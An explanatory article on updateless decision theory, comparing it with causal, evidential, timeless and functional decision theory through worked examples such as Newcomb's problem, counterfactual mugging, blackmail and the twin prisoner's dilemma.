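# Updateless decision theory as a candidate for a more rational way to decide

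## Choosing an act and choosing a plan

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent looks for the complete plan that seemed best before any evidence came in, then does what that plan prescribes for the situation it now faces. In most other theories, the agent revises its beliefs based on the evidence and then looks for the best act. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, first described UDT in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, and much of the work on it has appeared there since.

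In everyday decisions the two approaches lead to the same act. They lead to different acts when someone can predict what the agent would do and sets the payoffs accordingly. In some of those cases, an agent that follows UDT knowingly accepts a loss it could avoid, because a plan that includes the loss looked best at the outset. Philosophers and forum writers disagree about whether this is a more rational way to decide, a mistake, or an answer to a different question.

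### Utility, probability and policies

Decision theorists represent what an agent wants with a *utility* function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. An agent that does not know what an act will lead to can work out the act's *expected utility* by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. A bet that wins 10 units of utility with probability 0.4 and loses 3 otherwise has an expected utility of 4 − 1.8 = 2.2.

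According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the orthodox rule is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility. The entry describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality. Such an account does not settle which desires are appropriate or which beliefs are reasonable. UDT and its rivals all keep the expected utility rule, but they differ on which probabilities to use and whether the agent should compare acts or plans.

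A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking any of the evidence into account. The standard way to revise it is *conditioning*. On learning some evidence E, the agent replaces its probability for each hypothesis H with

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

The agent rules out every possibility that E excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. These revised probabilities are the *posterior*. To judge something *ex ante* is to judge it by the prior, the probabilities the agent had before the evidence arrived.

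A *policy* is a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes it as a mapping from observations to actions. The number of policies grows quickly with the number of possible observations. If there are two acts to choose from, two possible observations give four policies, and ten give 1,024.

With these terms the usual way of deciding comes out as a procedure:

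1. Observe: take in the evidence.
2. Update: condition a model of the world on it.
3. Predict: for each available act, work out from the updated model how likely each outcome is.
4. Choose: take the act with the highest expected utility.

We will call this procedure "model-based consequentialism", though the term is not established in the literature. The two leading decision theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), both follow it and differ only in the third step. There, a CDT agent predicts what each act would cause, while an EDT agent works out what it should expect if it performs the act, whether or not the act is the cause. Both theories are *updateful*, meaning that they evaluate acts using beliefs the agent has already updated on what it has seen.

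### One decision made both ways

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. To test the two approaches on this example, suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 and the morning forecast is right 80% of the time, both when it rains and when it doesn't. Carrying the umbrella lowers the walker's utility by 1, and getting wet lowers it by 5.

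A walker who chooses an act after hearing the forecast first needs the probability of rain given that forecast. The probability that it rains and the forecast says "rain" is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that it stays dry and the forecast says "rain" is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A "rain" forecast therefore has a probability of 0.38, and the probability of rain after one is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of about −3.16, compared with −1 for taking it. After a "dry" forecast, the probability of rain is 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10, and leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of about −0.48. The walker should take the umbrella after a "rain" forecast and leave it behind after a "dry" one.

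Now let the walker choose a plan the night before, using only the prior. There are four to compare.

| Policy | After "rain" | After "dry" | Ex ante expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | take | take | −1 |
| Never take it | leave | leave | −1.5 |
| Follow the forecast | take | leave | −0.68 |
| Defy the forecast | leave | take | −1.82 |

Following the forecast has the lowest expected loss. It loses 1 on the 38% of mornings with a "rain" forecast, plus 5 on the 6% of mornings when a "dry" forecast turns out wrong. The planner, without conditioning on anything, chooses the same acts that the walker would have chosen one at a time.

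The agreement is no accident of the numbers. The ex ante expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation:

EU(policy) = Σ P(observation) × EU(the policy's act, given that observation).

For the winning policy, the sum is 0.38 × (−1) + 0.62 × (−0.48) = −0.68. The act after a "rain" forecast affects only the first term and the act after a "dry" forecast only the second, so the planner can maximize each term separately. The probability of the forecast scales every option in its term equally, so it doesn't change which option is best. The rest of each term is the same calculation the walker makes after hearing the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein accordingly remark that "conditioning on observation is usually the best policy."

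Dai made the same point in the post that introduced the theory, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), with an urn of five red and five white balls. The balls are drawn one by one without replacement. Before each draw, an agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards accuracy. An agent that never conditions can look for the policy with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. That policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 at the start and 4/9 if the first ball was red. Conditioning gives the same answers. Dai noted that such an agent need not set the probability of excluded possibilities to zero. A possibility adds the same amount to the score of every option, and so does not affect the comparison, if the agent never receives its present observation in it and nothing in it depends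 on what the agent would do on receiving that observation.

A branch is the course of events that follows a given observation. Everything here assumes that the payoff in each branch depends only on the act the agent takes in that branch, and that the chance of reaching a branch does not depend on the agent's plans for the others. These assumptions hold for uncertainty about the weather or a draw from an urn, but they can fail when there is a *predictor*, someone who forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly.

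Suppose the walker has a neighbour who is an excellent judge of character. When the forecast is "dry", she gives the walker 4 units if she has concluded that the walker would have left the umbrella at home after a "rain" forecast. The plan of never taking the umbrella now scores −1.5 + 0.62 × 4 = 0.98, while following the forecast still scores −0.68. But a walker who has just heard a "rain" forecast knows that no gift is coming today, and that leaving the umbrella at home loses 3.16 units on average, compared with 1 for taking it. Under model-based consequentialism, the walker takes it. Under the best plan ex ante, the walker leaves it at home, because what the walker would do on a "rain" morning now affects the term for "dry" mornings, so the planner can no longer maximise the terms separately.

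### Newcomb's problem

The most famous predictor in the literature appears in a puzzle by William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give its usual form in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A powerful predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing.

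| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows EDT treats its own choice as evidence about the forecast. It expects to find the million if it one-boxes and to leave with $1,000 if it two-boxes, so it one-boxes. Cooper and colleagues work out a version in which the forecast is right only 75% of the time, and one-boxing still yields $750,000 on average, against $251,000 for two-boxing. With these sums, EDT favors one-boxing whenever the forecast is more than 50.05% accurate.

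A CDT agent reasons that the money is either already in the box or not, and that nothing it does now can change that. If q is its probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q, so the agent takes both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the difference to the probabilities used to compute expected utility, which depend on the option under consideration. CDT takes that dependence to be causal. Soares and Fallenstein describe one way to make this exact, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs. The agent draws a graph of what causes what, cuts the links that lead into its own act, sets the act by hand and traces the effects forward. In Newcomb's problem, the cut removes the connection between the choice and the forecast.

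The argument for two-boxing has the form "whatever the state of the world, this act does better". Arguments of this form work only if the states are independent of the acts. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a student who divides the future into passing an exam and failing it. Skipping study is more fun in either case, but it would be absurd to conclude that the student should skip it, since studying affects the chance of passing. The chapter distinguishes several senses of "independent". Two propositions are probabilistically independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and causally independent if neither has any causal influence on the other. The contents of Newcomb's opaque box are causally independent of the choice but probabilistically dependent on it. The disagreement between CDT and EDT is over which kind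 of independence the argument requires.

Other cases favour the causal side. *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice began, quotes one that Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In it, a lesion in the artery wall hardens the arteries and also makes people eat more cholesterol, while cholesterol harms no one and even slows the lesion's growth. Someone who believes all this is offered eggs Benedict. Refusing would be good news, since people without the lesion eat less cholesterol, but it would not remove an existing lesion. Skyrms held that a rational person would accept. David Lewis complained that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". EDT's defenders reply, as Ellery Eells did, that an agent who knows its own inclinations well enough already has the evidence that the act would provide, so the act gives it no further news.

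Neither side has won over the profession. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured two-boxing and 31.2% one-boxing.

Cooper and colleagues note that one-boxing is the best policy in Newcomb's problem when policies are assessed ex ante. The meaning of "ex ante" matters, they add, because if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, an agent planning by CDT at any later time would still plan to take both boxes, since no plan could then influence the forecast. Planning early is therefore not enough to secure the million. The planner must also count the link between choice and forecast even where it is not causal, as Cooper and colleagues do by assessing policies as EDT does.

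In Newcomb's problem, CDT and EDT recommend different acts, but EDT and UDT recommend the same one. The agent sees the same two boxes whatever the predictor did, so it has nothing to update on, and choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. In a variant, the second box is transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in it only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) observes that EDT and CDT agents reason alike here. When they see the million, they are choosing between a certain $1,000,000 and a certain $1,001,000, so they take both boxes. A good predictor foresees this and almost never fills the second box for them, whereas the plan of leaving the $1,000 is worth about $1,000,000 before the agent sees the boxes.

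Comparing whole policies would not help such agents if they still conditioned on what they observe. Once an agent has conditioned on seeing the million, it assigns probability zero to the box being empty, and the policy of taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concludes that an agent who wants to act as it would have precommitted to act must both choose a policy instead of an act and stop conditioning on what it observes.

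### Where the theory came from

The idea of deciding by policy is older than UDT. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and to a 2004 paper in which Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied it to an infinite decision problem. They also mention a similar procedure that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010.

The forum discussion that produced UDT began on LessWrong in March 2009, a month after the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started the site. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a predictor asks for $100 after a coin lands tails. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to anyone willing to hand over the $100 on tails. A reader later pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported much the same case in 2007, from conversations with Joshua Von Korff.

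Dai's first post followed on 13 August 2009. Yudkowsky had been working on a "timeless decision theory" but had not published it. Dai had little hope that he would publish it soon, and set out to combine ideas from the forum into a theory less prone to paradox. In the post, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which knows its own source code and must choose an output for the input it has received. His first example is Nesov's case. The name "updateless decision theory" came later.

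Dai's original algorithm looked for the best act for the observation at hand, on the assumption that such choices would produce the best overall plan. Dai found an apparent counterexample and, in February 2010, published a revised theory that first selects the whole policy and then takes the act it prescribes for the observation. *Updateless Decision Theory*, the LessWrong wiki's entry, lists this version as UDT 1.1.

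## What updateless decision theory tells an agent to do

Both versions of UDT tell an agent to maximize expected utility, as EDT does. They differ from EDT in what the agent supposes to be true when it calculates an option's expected utility.

### The three rules

Let U be the utility of the outcome, A the act the agent performs, O what it observes, and x the particular observation it has made. S is the agent's decision algorithm, which takes an observation and returns an act, so S(x) is the act it returns for x. E[U | C] is the expected utility according to the agent's prior, on the supposition that C is true. The rules are then:

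- EDT: perform the act a with the highest E[U | A = a, O = x].
- UDT 1.0: perform the act a with the highest E[U | S(x) = a].
- UDT 1.1: find the policy f with the highest E[U | S = f], and perform f(x).

The EDT rule updates by conditioning on O = x. A CDT agent also conditions on O = x, but it treats its act as an intervention in a causal graph rather than as evidence. The EDT formula is undefined for an act to which the agent gives probability zero, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) leaves such acts out of the comparison.

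UDT 1.0 does not condition on O = x. The observation still appears in S(x), but only to identify which of the algorithm's outputs the agent is deciding on. S(x) = a means that the algorithm returns a for x, which can be true even in a branch where the agent never observes x. A predictor in that branch may know this and act on it, so the choice of a can affect the expected utility there. An EDT agent has already excluded that branch by conditioning on O = x.

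A UDT 1.1 agent supposes a whole table of outputs at once, where S = f means that the algorithm returns f(o) for every possible observation o. With two acts and ten possible observations, a UDT 1.0 agent compares two expected utilities each time it observes something, while a UDT 1.1 agent makes a single comparison among 1,024, one for each possible table.

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) reduces the theory to one instruction: choose the act, or the probability distribution over acts, that maximizes *unconditional* expected utility. "Unconditional" means that the agent does not condition on what it has observed. The agent still has to suppose that it makes each choice in turn to compare its options.

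### Dai's algorithm

*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a program S that receives a string of bits X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y. Returning Y affects anything that depends on what S does with X. For example, another program that calls S as a subroutine with input X receives Y, and one can trace what that program does next. Dai called these effects the computational consequences of Y.

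Logical consequences also include effects on programs that never call S but contain something logically connected to it. This could be a subroutine with different code that always gives the same answers as S, or one that always returns the first bit of S's answer.

Dai treated the physical universe as a program that contains S. The agent may not know which program describes its universe, so its designer gives it a list of world-programs, ⟨P1, P2, …⟩. An *execution history* is a record of everything that happens when one of these programs runs. The utility function assigns a number to each combination of histories, ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, one per program. If the agent values what happens in each program independently of the others, this function reduces to a probability for each program and a utility for each of its possible histories.

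The agent also needs to estimate which histories would follow from each output. Dai gave this job to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and left open how it would work. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the subroutine as a function M. If E is a combination of histories, M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as in E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of returning Y is then

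EU(Y, given input X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every combination E. The algorithm returns the Y with the highest total. This is the UDT 1.0 rule written out, with M supplying the probabilities on the supposition that S(X) = Y.

For UDT 1.1, McAllister replaces X and Y with a whole mapping f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

This formula doesn't depend on which input the algorithm receives, so the algorithm can find the best mapping in advance, store it, and look up the answer when an input arrives.

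Dai listed two open problems: how to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. As *the entangled dimensions of decision theory 5* (2026) points out, Dai also used expected utility as a placeholder and did not derive it. Someone could therefore accept the updateless part of the theory but evaluate gambles in another way.

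### Counterfactual mugging

Dai wrote Nesov's counterfactual mugging as a short world-program, swapping the sides of the coin so that the predictor asks for money after heads:

1. The agent starts with $100, and a fair coin lands heads or tails.
2. On heads, the program runs S with the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", the program subtracts $100 from the balance.
3. On tails, the program runs the predictor, which forecasts what S would return for "heads". If the forecast is "give $100", the program adds $10,000.

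The agent's answer to "heads" determines what the agent does on heads and what a good predictor forecasts on tails. If the predictor is always right and utility equals the final balance, the results are as follows.

| Answer to "heads" | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

UDT recommends paying because the average payoff is $4,950 higher, which is the expected gain Nesov calculated in *Counterfactual Mugging*. An EDT agent that has seen the coin land heads conditions on O = heads, so it considers only the heads column. It compares losing nothing with losing $100 and refuses. The two agents disagree about whether the tails column should count, even if they agree on every number in the table.

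Nesov ruled out several easier reasons for paying. The predictor, Omega, is completely honest and will never come back, and handing over the money changes nothing else in the world. The agent also could not have signed a contract beforehand that would cost it $1,000 if it refused, because it first hears of the deal after the coin has landed. A UDT agent does not need the contract because, according to *Updateless Decision Theory*, it should behave as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of each one beforehand.

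The predictor does not have to be very good. Suppose its forecast is right with probability p, whether the agent would pay or refuse. Paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads. On tails, it has its original $100 plus a chance p of the prize, so the average is

½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000p) = 50 + 5,000p.

An agent that refuses keeps its $100 on both sides of the coin, and on tails it also wins the prize if the predictor makes a mistake. Its average is

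½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000(1 − p)) = 5,100 − 5,000p.

Paying is better when 50 + 5,000p is greater than 5,100 − 5,000p, which is true when p is above 0.505. A predictor that is right 51% of the time is accurate enough, because the prize is a hundred times the payment.

If the predictor makes one kind of error more often than the other, the decision depends on how much the agent's answer shifts the forecast. Paying costs $100 on heads. On tails, it adds an average of $10,000 multiplied by the increase in the chance that the predictor forecasts payment. Paying is therefore better if that chance rises by more than one percentage point. Suppose the predictor forecasts payment for 97% of the agents who would pay and 95% of those who would refuse. It is wrong about 95% of refusers, but UDT still recommends paying because the two-point difference is worth an average of $200 on tails.

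The recommendation also depends on which world-programs are on the list and how much weight each has. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability w to meeting No-mega and 1 − w to meeting Omega, and both predict perfectly. A policy of paying Omega gains $4,950 on average in the Omega program and nothing in the No-mega program. A policy of refusing gains $10,000 in the No-mega program and nothing in the other. Paying is better only if

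4,950 × (1 − w) > 10,000 × w,

which holds when w is below about 0.33. An updateless agent makes this comparison even when Omega is standing in front of it and No-mega is nowhere to be seen.

### Threats

Payoffs can depend on what people expect of an agent even if nobody has superhuman powers of prediction. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. He steals a small amount anyway. Revenge would now only add to her losses, so under CDT she should let it go. Standard game theory gives the same answer, because it allows only plans that would still be worth following at every later point, a requirement called subgame perfection.

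UDT drops the requirement. Suppose Alice loses 10 units of utility if Bob steals from her, and another 20 if she then takes revenge. Bob can tell whether she would take revenge. He has a 50% chance of stealing from her if she would let the theft go, but only a 5% chance if she would take revenge. The expected utility is 0.5 × (−10) = −5 if her policy is to let it go and 0.05 × (−30) = −1.5 if her policy is to take revenge. UDT therefore recommends revenge, even after the theft. If the chance of theft under the revenge policy were 20% instead of 5%, that policy would have an expected utility of −6, and UDT would recommend letting it go.

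The same kind of calculation can favor refusing to give in to a threat. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who releases a destructive computer virus only when confident that the victim will pay $100 million to stop it. If it isn't stopped, the virus will cost the victim at least $150 million. Once it is out, a CDT agent pays, since $100 million is the smaller loss. A victim with a policy of refusing loses nothing if the blackmailer can foresee the refusal, because the blackmailer then never releases the virus.

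### Why UDT 1.1 chooses whole policies

A UDT 1.0 agent supposes only one entry in its lookup table at a time, so it has to rely on its beliefs about the other entries, and those beliefs can lead it to choose badly. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which an experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing.

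Suppose the agent sees heads. Each answer is worth the amount named, multiplied by the chance that the agent would give the same answer after tails:

E[U | S(heads) = $10] = 10 × P(S(tails) = $10 | S(heads) = $10)

E[U | S(heads) = $20] = 20 × P(S(tails) = $20 | S(heads) = $20)

An agent that is sure its two answers will match picks $20, but UDT 1.0 doesn't guarantee that it will be sure. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that it would say "$10" after tails, regardless of what it says after heads. Then, after heads, saying "$10" has an expected value of 10 × 0.9 = $9 and saying "$20" has an expected value of 20 × 0.1 = $2, so it says "$10". If it has the same belief about heads, it also says "$10" after tails. It therefore gets $10 every time, as it thought it probably would. An agent with beliefs of this form says "$10" whenever it thinks the chance of saying "$10" after the other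 coin result is above two thirds.

A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible policies instead.

| After heads | After tails | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |

Each row specifies both answers, so the agent does not have to guess what it would have said if the coin had landed the other way. It picks the last row and says "$20" whichever side it sees.

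Dai's own counterexample to UDT 1.0 involves two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2. Each copy knows its number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. They get $10 each if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will choose the same letter, A and B both look worthless. If it assumes that copy 2 will choose the opposite letter, both look worth $10, and it may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

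Under UDT 1.1, each copy looks for the best mapping from numbers to letters. Two mappings earn the money: A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, or the reverse. If both copies break the tie the same way, for example by taking the first mapping on a list, they choose different letters. This requires the copies to have the same algorithm and preferences.

A UDT 1.0 agent could also succeed if its mathematical intuition happened to favor A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. But the designer of that intuition would then have had to coordinate the copies in advance. UDT 1.1 makes this coordination part of the agent's decision.

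### Updateless agents still use evidence

An updateless agent has to know what it has observed to find out which act its policy prescribes, although the word "updateless" can suggest that it ignores what it sees. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* took the theory to mean that an agent fixes its policy now and never updates it, and could not see why anyone would prefer an old prior to current beliefs. Another replied that the agent can still act differently in different circumstances.

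Dai's example of an urn with five red and five white balls shows how much a good policy can depend on evidence. For each draw, the agent scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the color drawn, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and any other scores less. *Towards a New Decision Theory* includes a sample run of the best policy.

| Draw | Stated chance of red | Ball drawn |
|---|---|---|
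| 1 | 0.500 | red |
| 2 | 0.444 | red |
| 3 | 0.375 | white |
| 4 | 0.429 | white |
| 5 | 0.500 | red |
| 6 | 0.400 | red |
| 7 | 0.250 | red |
| 8 | 0 | white |
| 9 | 0 | white |
| 10 | 0 | white |

The best policy's predictions go down after a red ball and up after a white one, and they stay at zero once the red balls have run out. Its total score is about −7.98 whatever the order of the colors, while an agent that ignored the draws and said 0.5 every time would score −10. The policy's score is constant because the probabilities it gives to the colors actually drawn always multiply to 1/252, which is the probability of each of the 252 equally likely color orders.

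The 0.444 on the second draw comes from counting the orders in which the balls can be drawn. The ten balls, treated as distinct, can come out in 3,628,800 orders. What the agent says after a first red ball affects its score only in the 1,814,400 orders that begin with red. The second ball is also red in 806,400 of those, or four ninths. Under logarithmic scoring, the best number to state is the actual frequency, so the best policy is to state 4/9, which is also the answer from Bayes's rule. Dai also described a cruder method, which is to generate many random policies, calculate the average score of each, and keep the best.

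An updateless agent chooses among policies, and one of these is to update on the evidence and then take the best act. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, but the reverse is not always possible. The best policy therefore can never do worse than updating when both are judged by the prior.

Ordinary updating can go wrong when an agent forgets, as well as when it faces predictors, which AlephNeil calls "telepathic robots". Suppose a driver wants to leave the highway at the second exit, but cannot tell the two exits apart or remember passing the first. The driver needs one instruction for both exits. Always leaving takes the driver off too early, and always continuing misses the second exit, so the best policy may be to leave with some probability between 0 and 1. The chance that the driver is at the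 second exit depends on that probability, so the driver cannot calculate that chance without first choosing a policy.

An updateless agent also differs from one that simply sticks to its plans. The philosopher Edward McClennen used the term "resolute" for an agent that updates its beliefs but carries out its earlier plan. *the entangled dimensions of decision theory 5* notes that resolute and updateless agents may behave alike in some problems, but that resoluteness concerns an agent's attitude to an earlier plan, while updatelessness concerns the point of view from which it chooses a policy. In counterfactual mugging, a resolute agent that first hears of the deal after the coin has landed has no earlier plan to carry out, whereas an updateless agent can still work out which policy looks best by its prior and follow it.

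### Timeless and functional decision theory

UDT began partly as a guess at Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Under both theories, an agent considers what would follow if its decision algorithm had a particular output, including the effects on copies and predictors, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But an agent using timeless decision theory still updates on what it observes, and so refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

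Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, is closer to UDT, and they name Dai's work among its forerunners. An FDT agent has a graph of what depends on what, both logically and causally. For each act, it sets the output of its decision function to that act and traces the effects through the graph. When it observes x, it considers changes to its output for x, but it does not condition on having observed x.

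The formula in *Functional Decision Theory* compares acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that compares policies. The two versions give the same answers to the problems discussed in the paper.

| Theory | Compares | Updates on the observation? | What the agent supposes about each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | acts | yes | it intervenes to set its physical act |
| EDT | acts | yes | it learns that it performs the act |
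| Timeless decision theory | acts | yes | it intervenes to set its algorithm's output |
| UDT 1.0 | acts | no | its algorithm returns the act for this observation |
| UDT 1.1 | policies | no | its algorithm follows the whole policy |
| FDT | acts or policies | no | it intervenes to set its algorithm's output |

UDT 1.1 and the policy version of FDT differ mainly in how the agent considers outputs that its algorithm might not produce. FDT adapts the method of intervening on a causal graph. *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse this approach and hopes for one in which the agent conditions on its output, as in EDT, using probabilities that cover logical facts.

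Yudkowsky and Soares mention such a version of FDT, and its formula has the same form as UDT 1.0. They do not use it because they have no definition of conditional probability that works for false logical statements. If an algorithm returns "pay" for a given input, then "the algorithm returns 'refuse' for that input" is logically false, like a wrong sum in arithmetic, but the agent has to suppose it to compare paying with refusing.

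## How the theory reasons about what did not happen

An agent that follows UDT has to consider both what it would have done if it had observed something else and what would be true if its algorithm returned a different answer. Soares and Fallenstein treat these as separate ideas that Dai's theory combines. Ordinary probability theory can handle different observations, but nobody has a satisfactory general method for working out what would be true if the algorithm returned a different answer.

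### Keeping a card secret

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use a card game to show why an observation that never occurred can matter. Alice draws a card equally likely to be High or Low. She may show it to Bob, who then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High. They play only once. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

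Bob does best by stating what he believes. If he thinks the chance of a High card is q and states p, his expected loss is (1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)², which is smallest when p = q. Alice wants p to be as low as possible.

Suppose Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, Bob may suspect that it is High, in which case she loses money. So if Alice decides only after seeing her card, using only what she then knows, she will show it. But Bob can work this out too. Whenever she hides her card, he concludes that it is High, because she would have shown a Low one. He then says 1, and she loses $1.

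If Bob correctly works out Alice's policy, her four options compare as follows.

| Policy | Loss with a Low card | Loss with a High card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only Low | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only High | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Bob learns nothing only if Alice never shows her card, in which case he says ½ and she loses 25 cents. This policy requires Alice to accept a loss she could easily avoid when her card is Low, but it saves her 75 cents when her card is High. Demski and Garrabrant note that the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

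When Alice holds a Low card and asks what would have happened if it had been High, her supposition is called an *observation counterfactual*. The question has a clear answer because the card could have been High. Her prior gives that possibility a probability of ½, and her algorithm can process the input "High" as easily as "Low".

An observation can also be a forecast of the agent's own behavior. If an agent always does the opposite of what it hears forecast, an accurate predictor cannot announce any forecast to it. If the agent would fulfill any of several forecasts, the predictor can steer it by choosing which one to announce. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agent chooses how it would respond to each forecast, and it can choose responses that work to its advantage.

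### Why choosing policies is not enough

An agent could compare whole policies, as Alice does, but evaluate each one as CDT does, by considering only what the policy causes. Such an agent would still refuse to pay the blackmailer with the computer virus, because a policy of refusing keeps the virus from being released.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant, "retro blackmail", in which this agent fails. The victim is an AI system, and the blackmailer already has a copy of its original source code. Before the blackmailer decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself so that it could never pay. The blackmailer knows this and uses the old code to predict whether the system will do so.

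If the system is the kind that would rewrite itself, the blackmailer foresees this and leaves it alone. But a system that counts only causal effects reasons that its decision now cannot change what the old copy of its code would do. If the copy would refuse to pay, no virus is coming and the rewrite is useless. If the copy would pay, the virus is coming, and the rewrite is harmful because paying will be cheaper than refusing. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the system might even spend $49 million to prevent someone else from making the change, since once the virus was out, being unable to pay would mean losing $150 million instead of $100 million.

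The system can see why it should rewrite itself only if it recognizes that the copy runs the same algorithm and will reach the same conclusion. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* draws a similar distinction. In its model of Newcomb's problem, an updateless version of CDT takes one box because the agent's policy is a physical cause of the forecast. When an agent faces its twin, neither agent's policy causes the other's, and the two are linked only logically.

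### Supposing a different answer

The standard case of such a twin is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the agent these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

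Both players run the same deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input. A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p to its twin cooperating. It values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, so it defects, and so does its twin. A UDT agent first supposes that their shared algorithm returns "cooperate", which gives each player 2, and then that it returns "defect", which gives each player 1. It cooperates because the first outcome is better.

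One of those suppositions must be a contradiction, like a wrong sum, because the algorithm has only one output. Philosophers call such a supposition a *counterpossible*, or a *logical counterfactual* when it supposes a different output for a fixed computation.

Causal counterfactuals are much easier to handle than logical ones. To work out what would have happened if a sprinkler had been on, one can ignore whatever made someone turn it off, set it to "on" and conclude that the grass would be wet. This describes a coherent world, which a logical counterfactual cannot do. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, a rule known as the principle of explosion. If the algorithm in fact returns "cooperate", then "if it returns 'defect', the agent gets 1" is true in formal logic, but so is "if it returns 'defect', the agent gets a million".

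People nevertheless treat some counterpossibles as more sensible than others. Soares and Fallenstein's example is P = NP, the hypothesis that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If it were true, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. That conditional would seem right even to someone who had a proof that P and NP differ, but formal logic gives no reason to prefer it to the claim that encryption would become stronger.

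Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, which are claims about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. They consider this a technical problem rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and an FDT agent only needs to evaluate counterpossibles about how a change in its output would affect things like a predictor's forecast. The comparison with mathematicians is less helpful for an agent that already knows what it will do than for one that hasn't yet worked it out.

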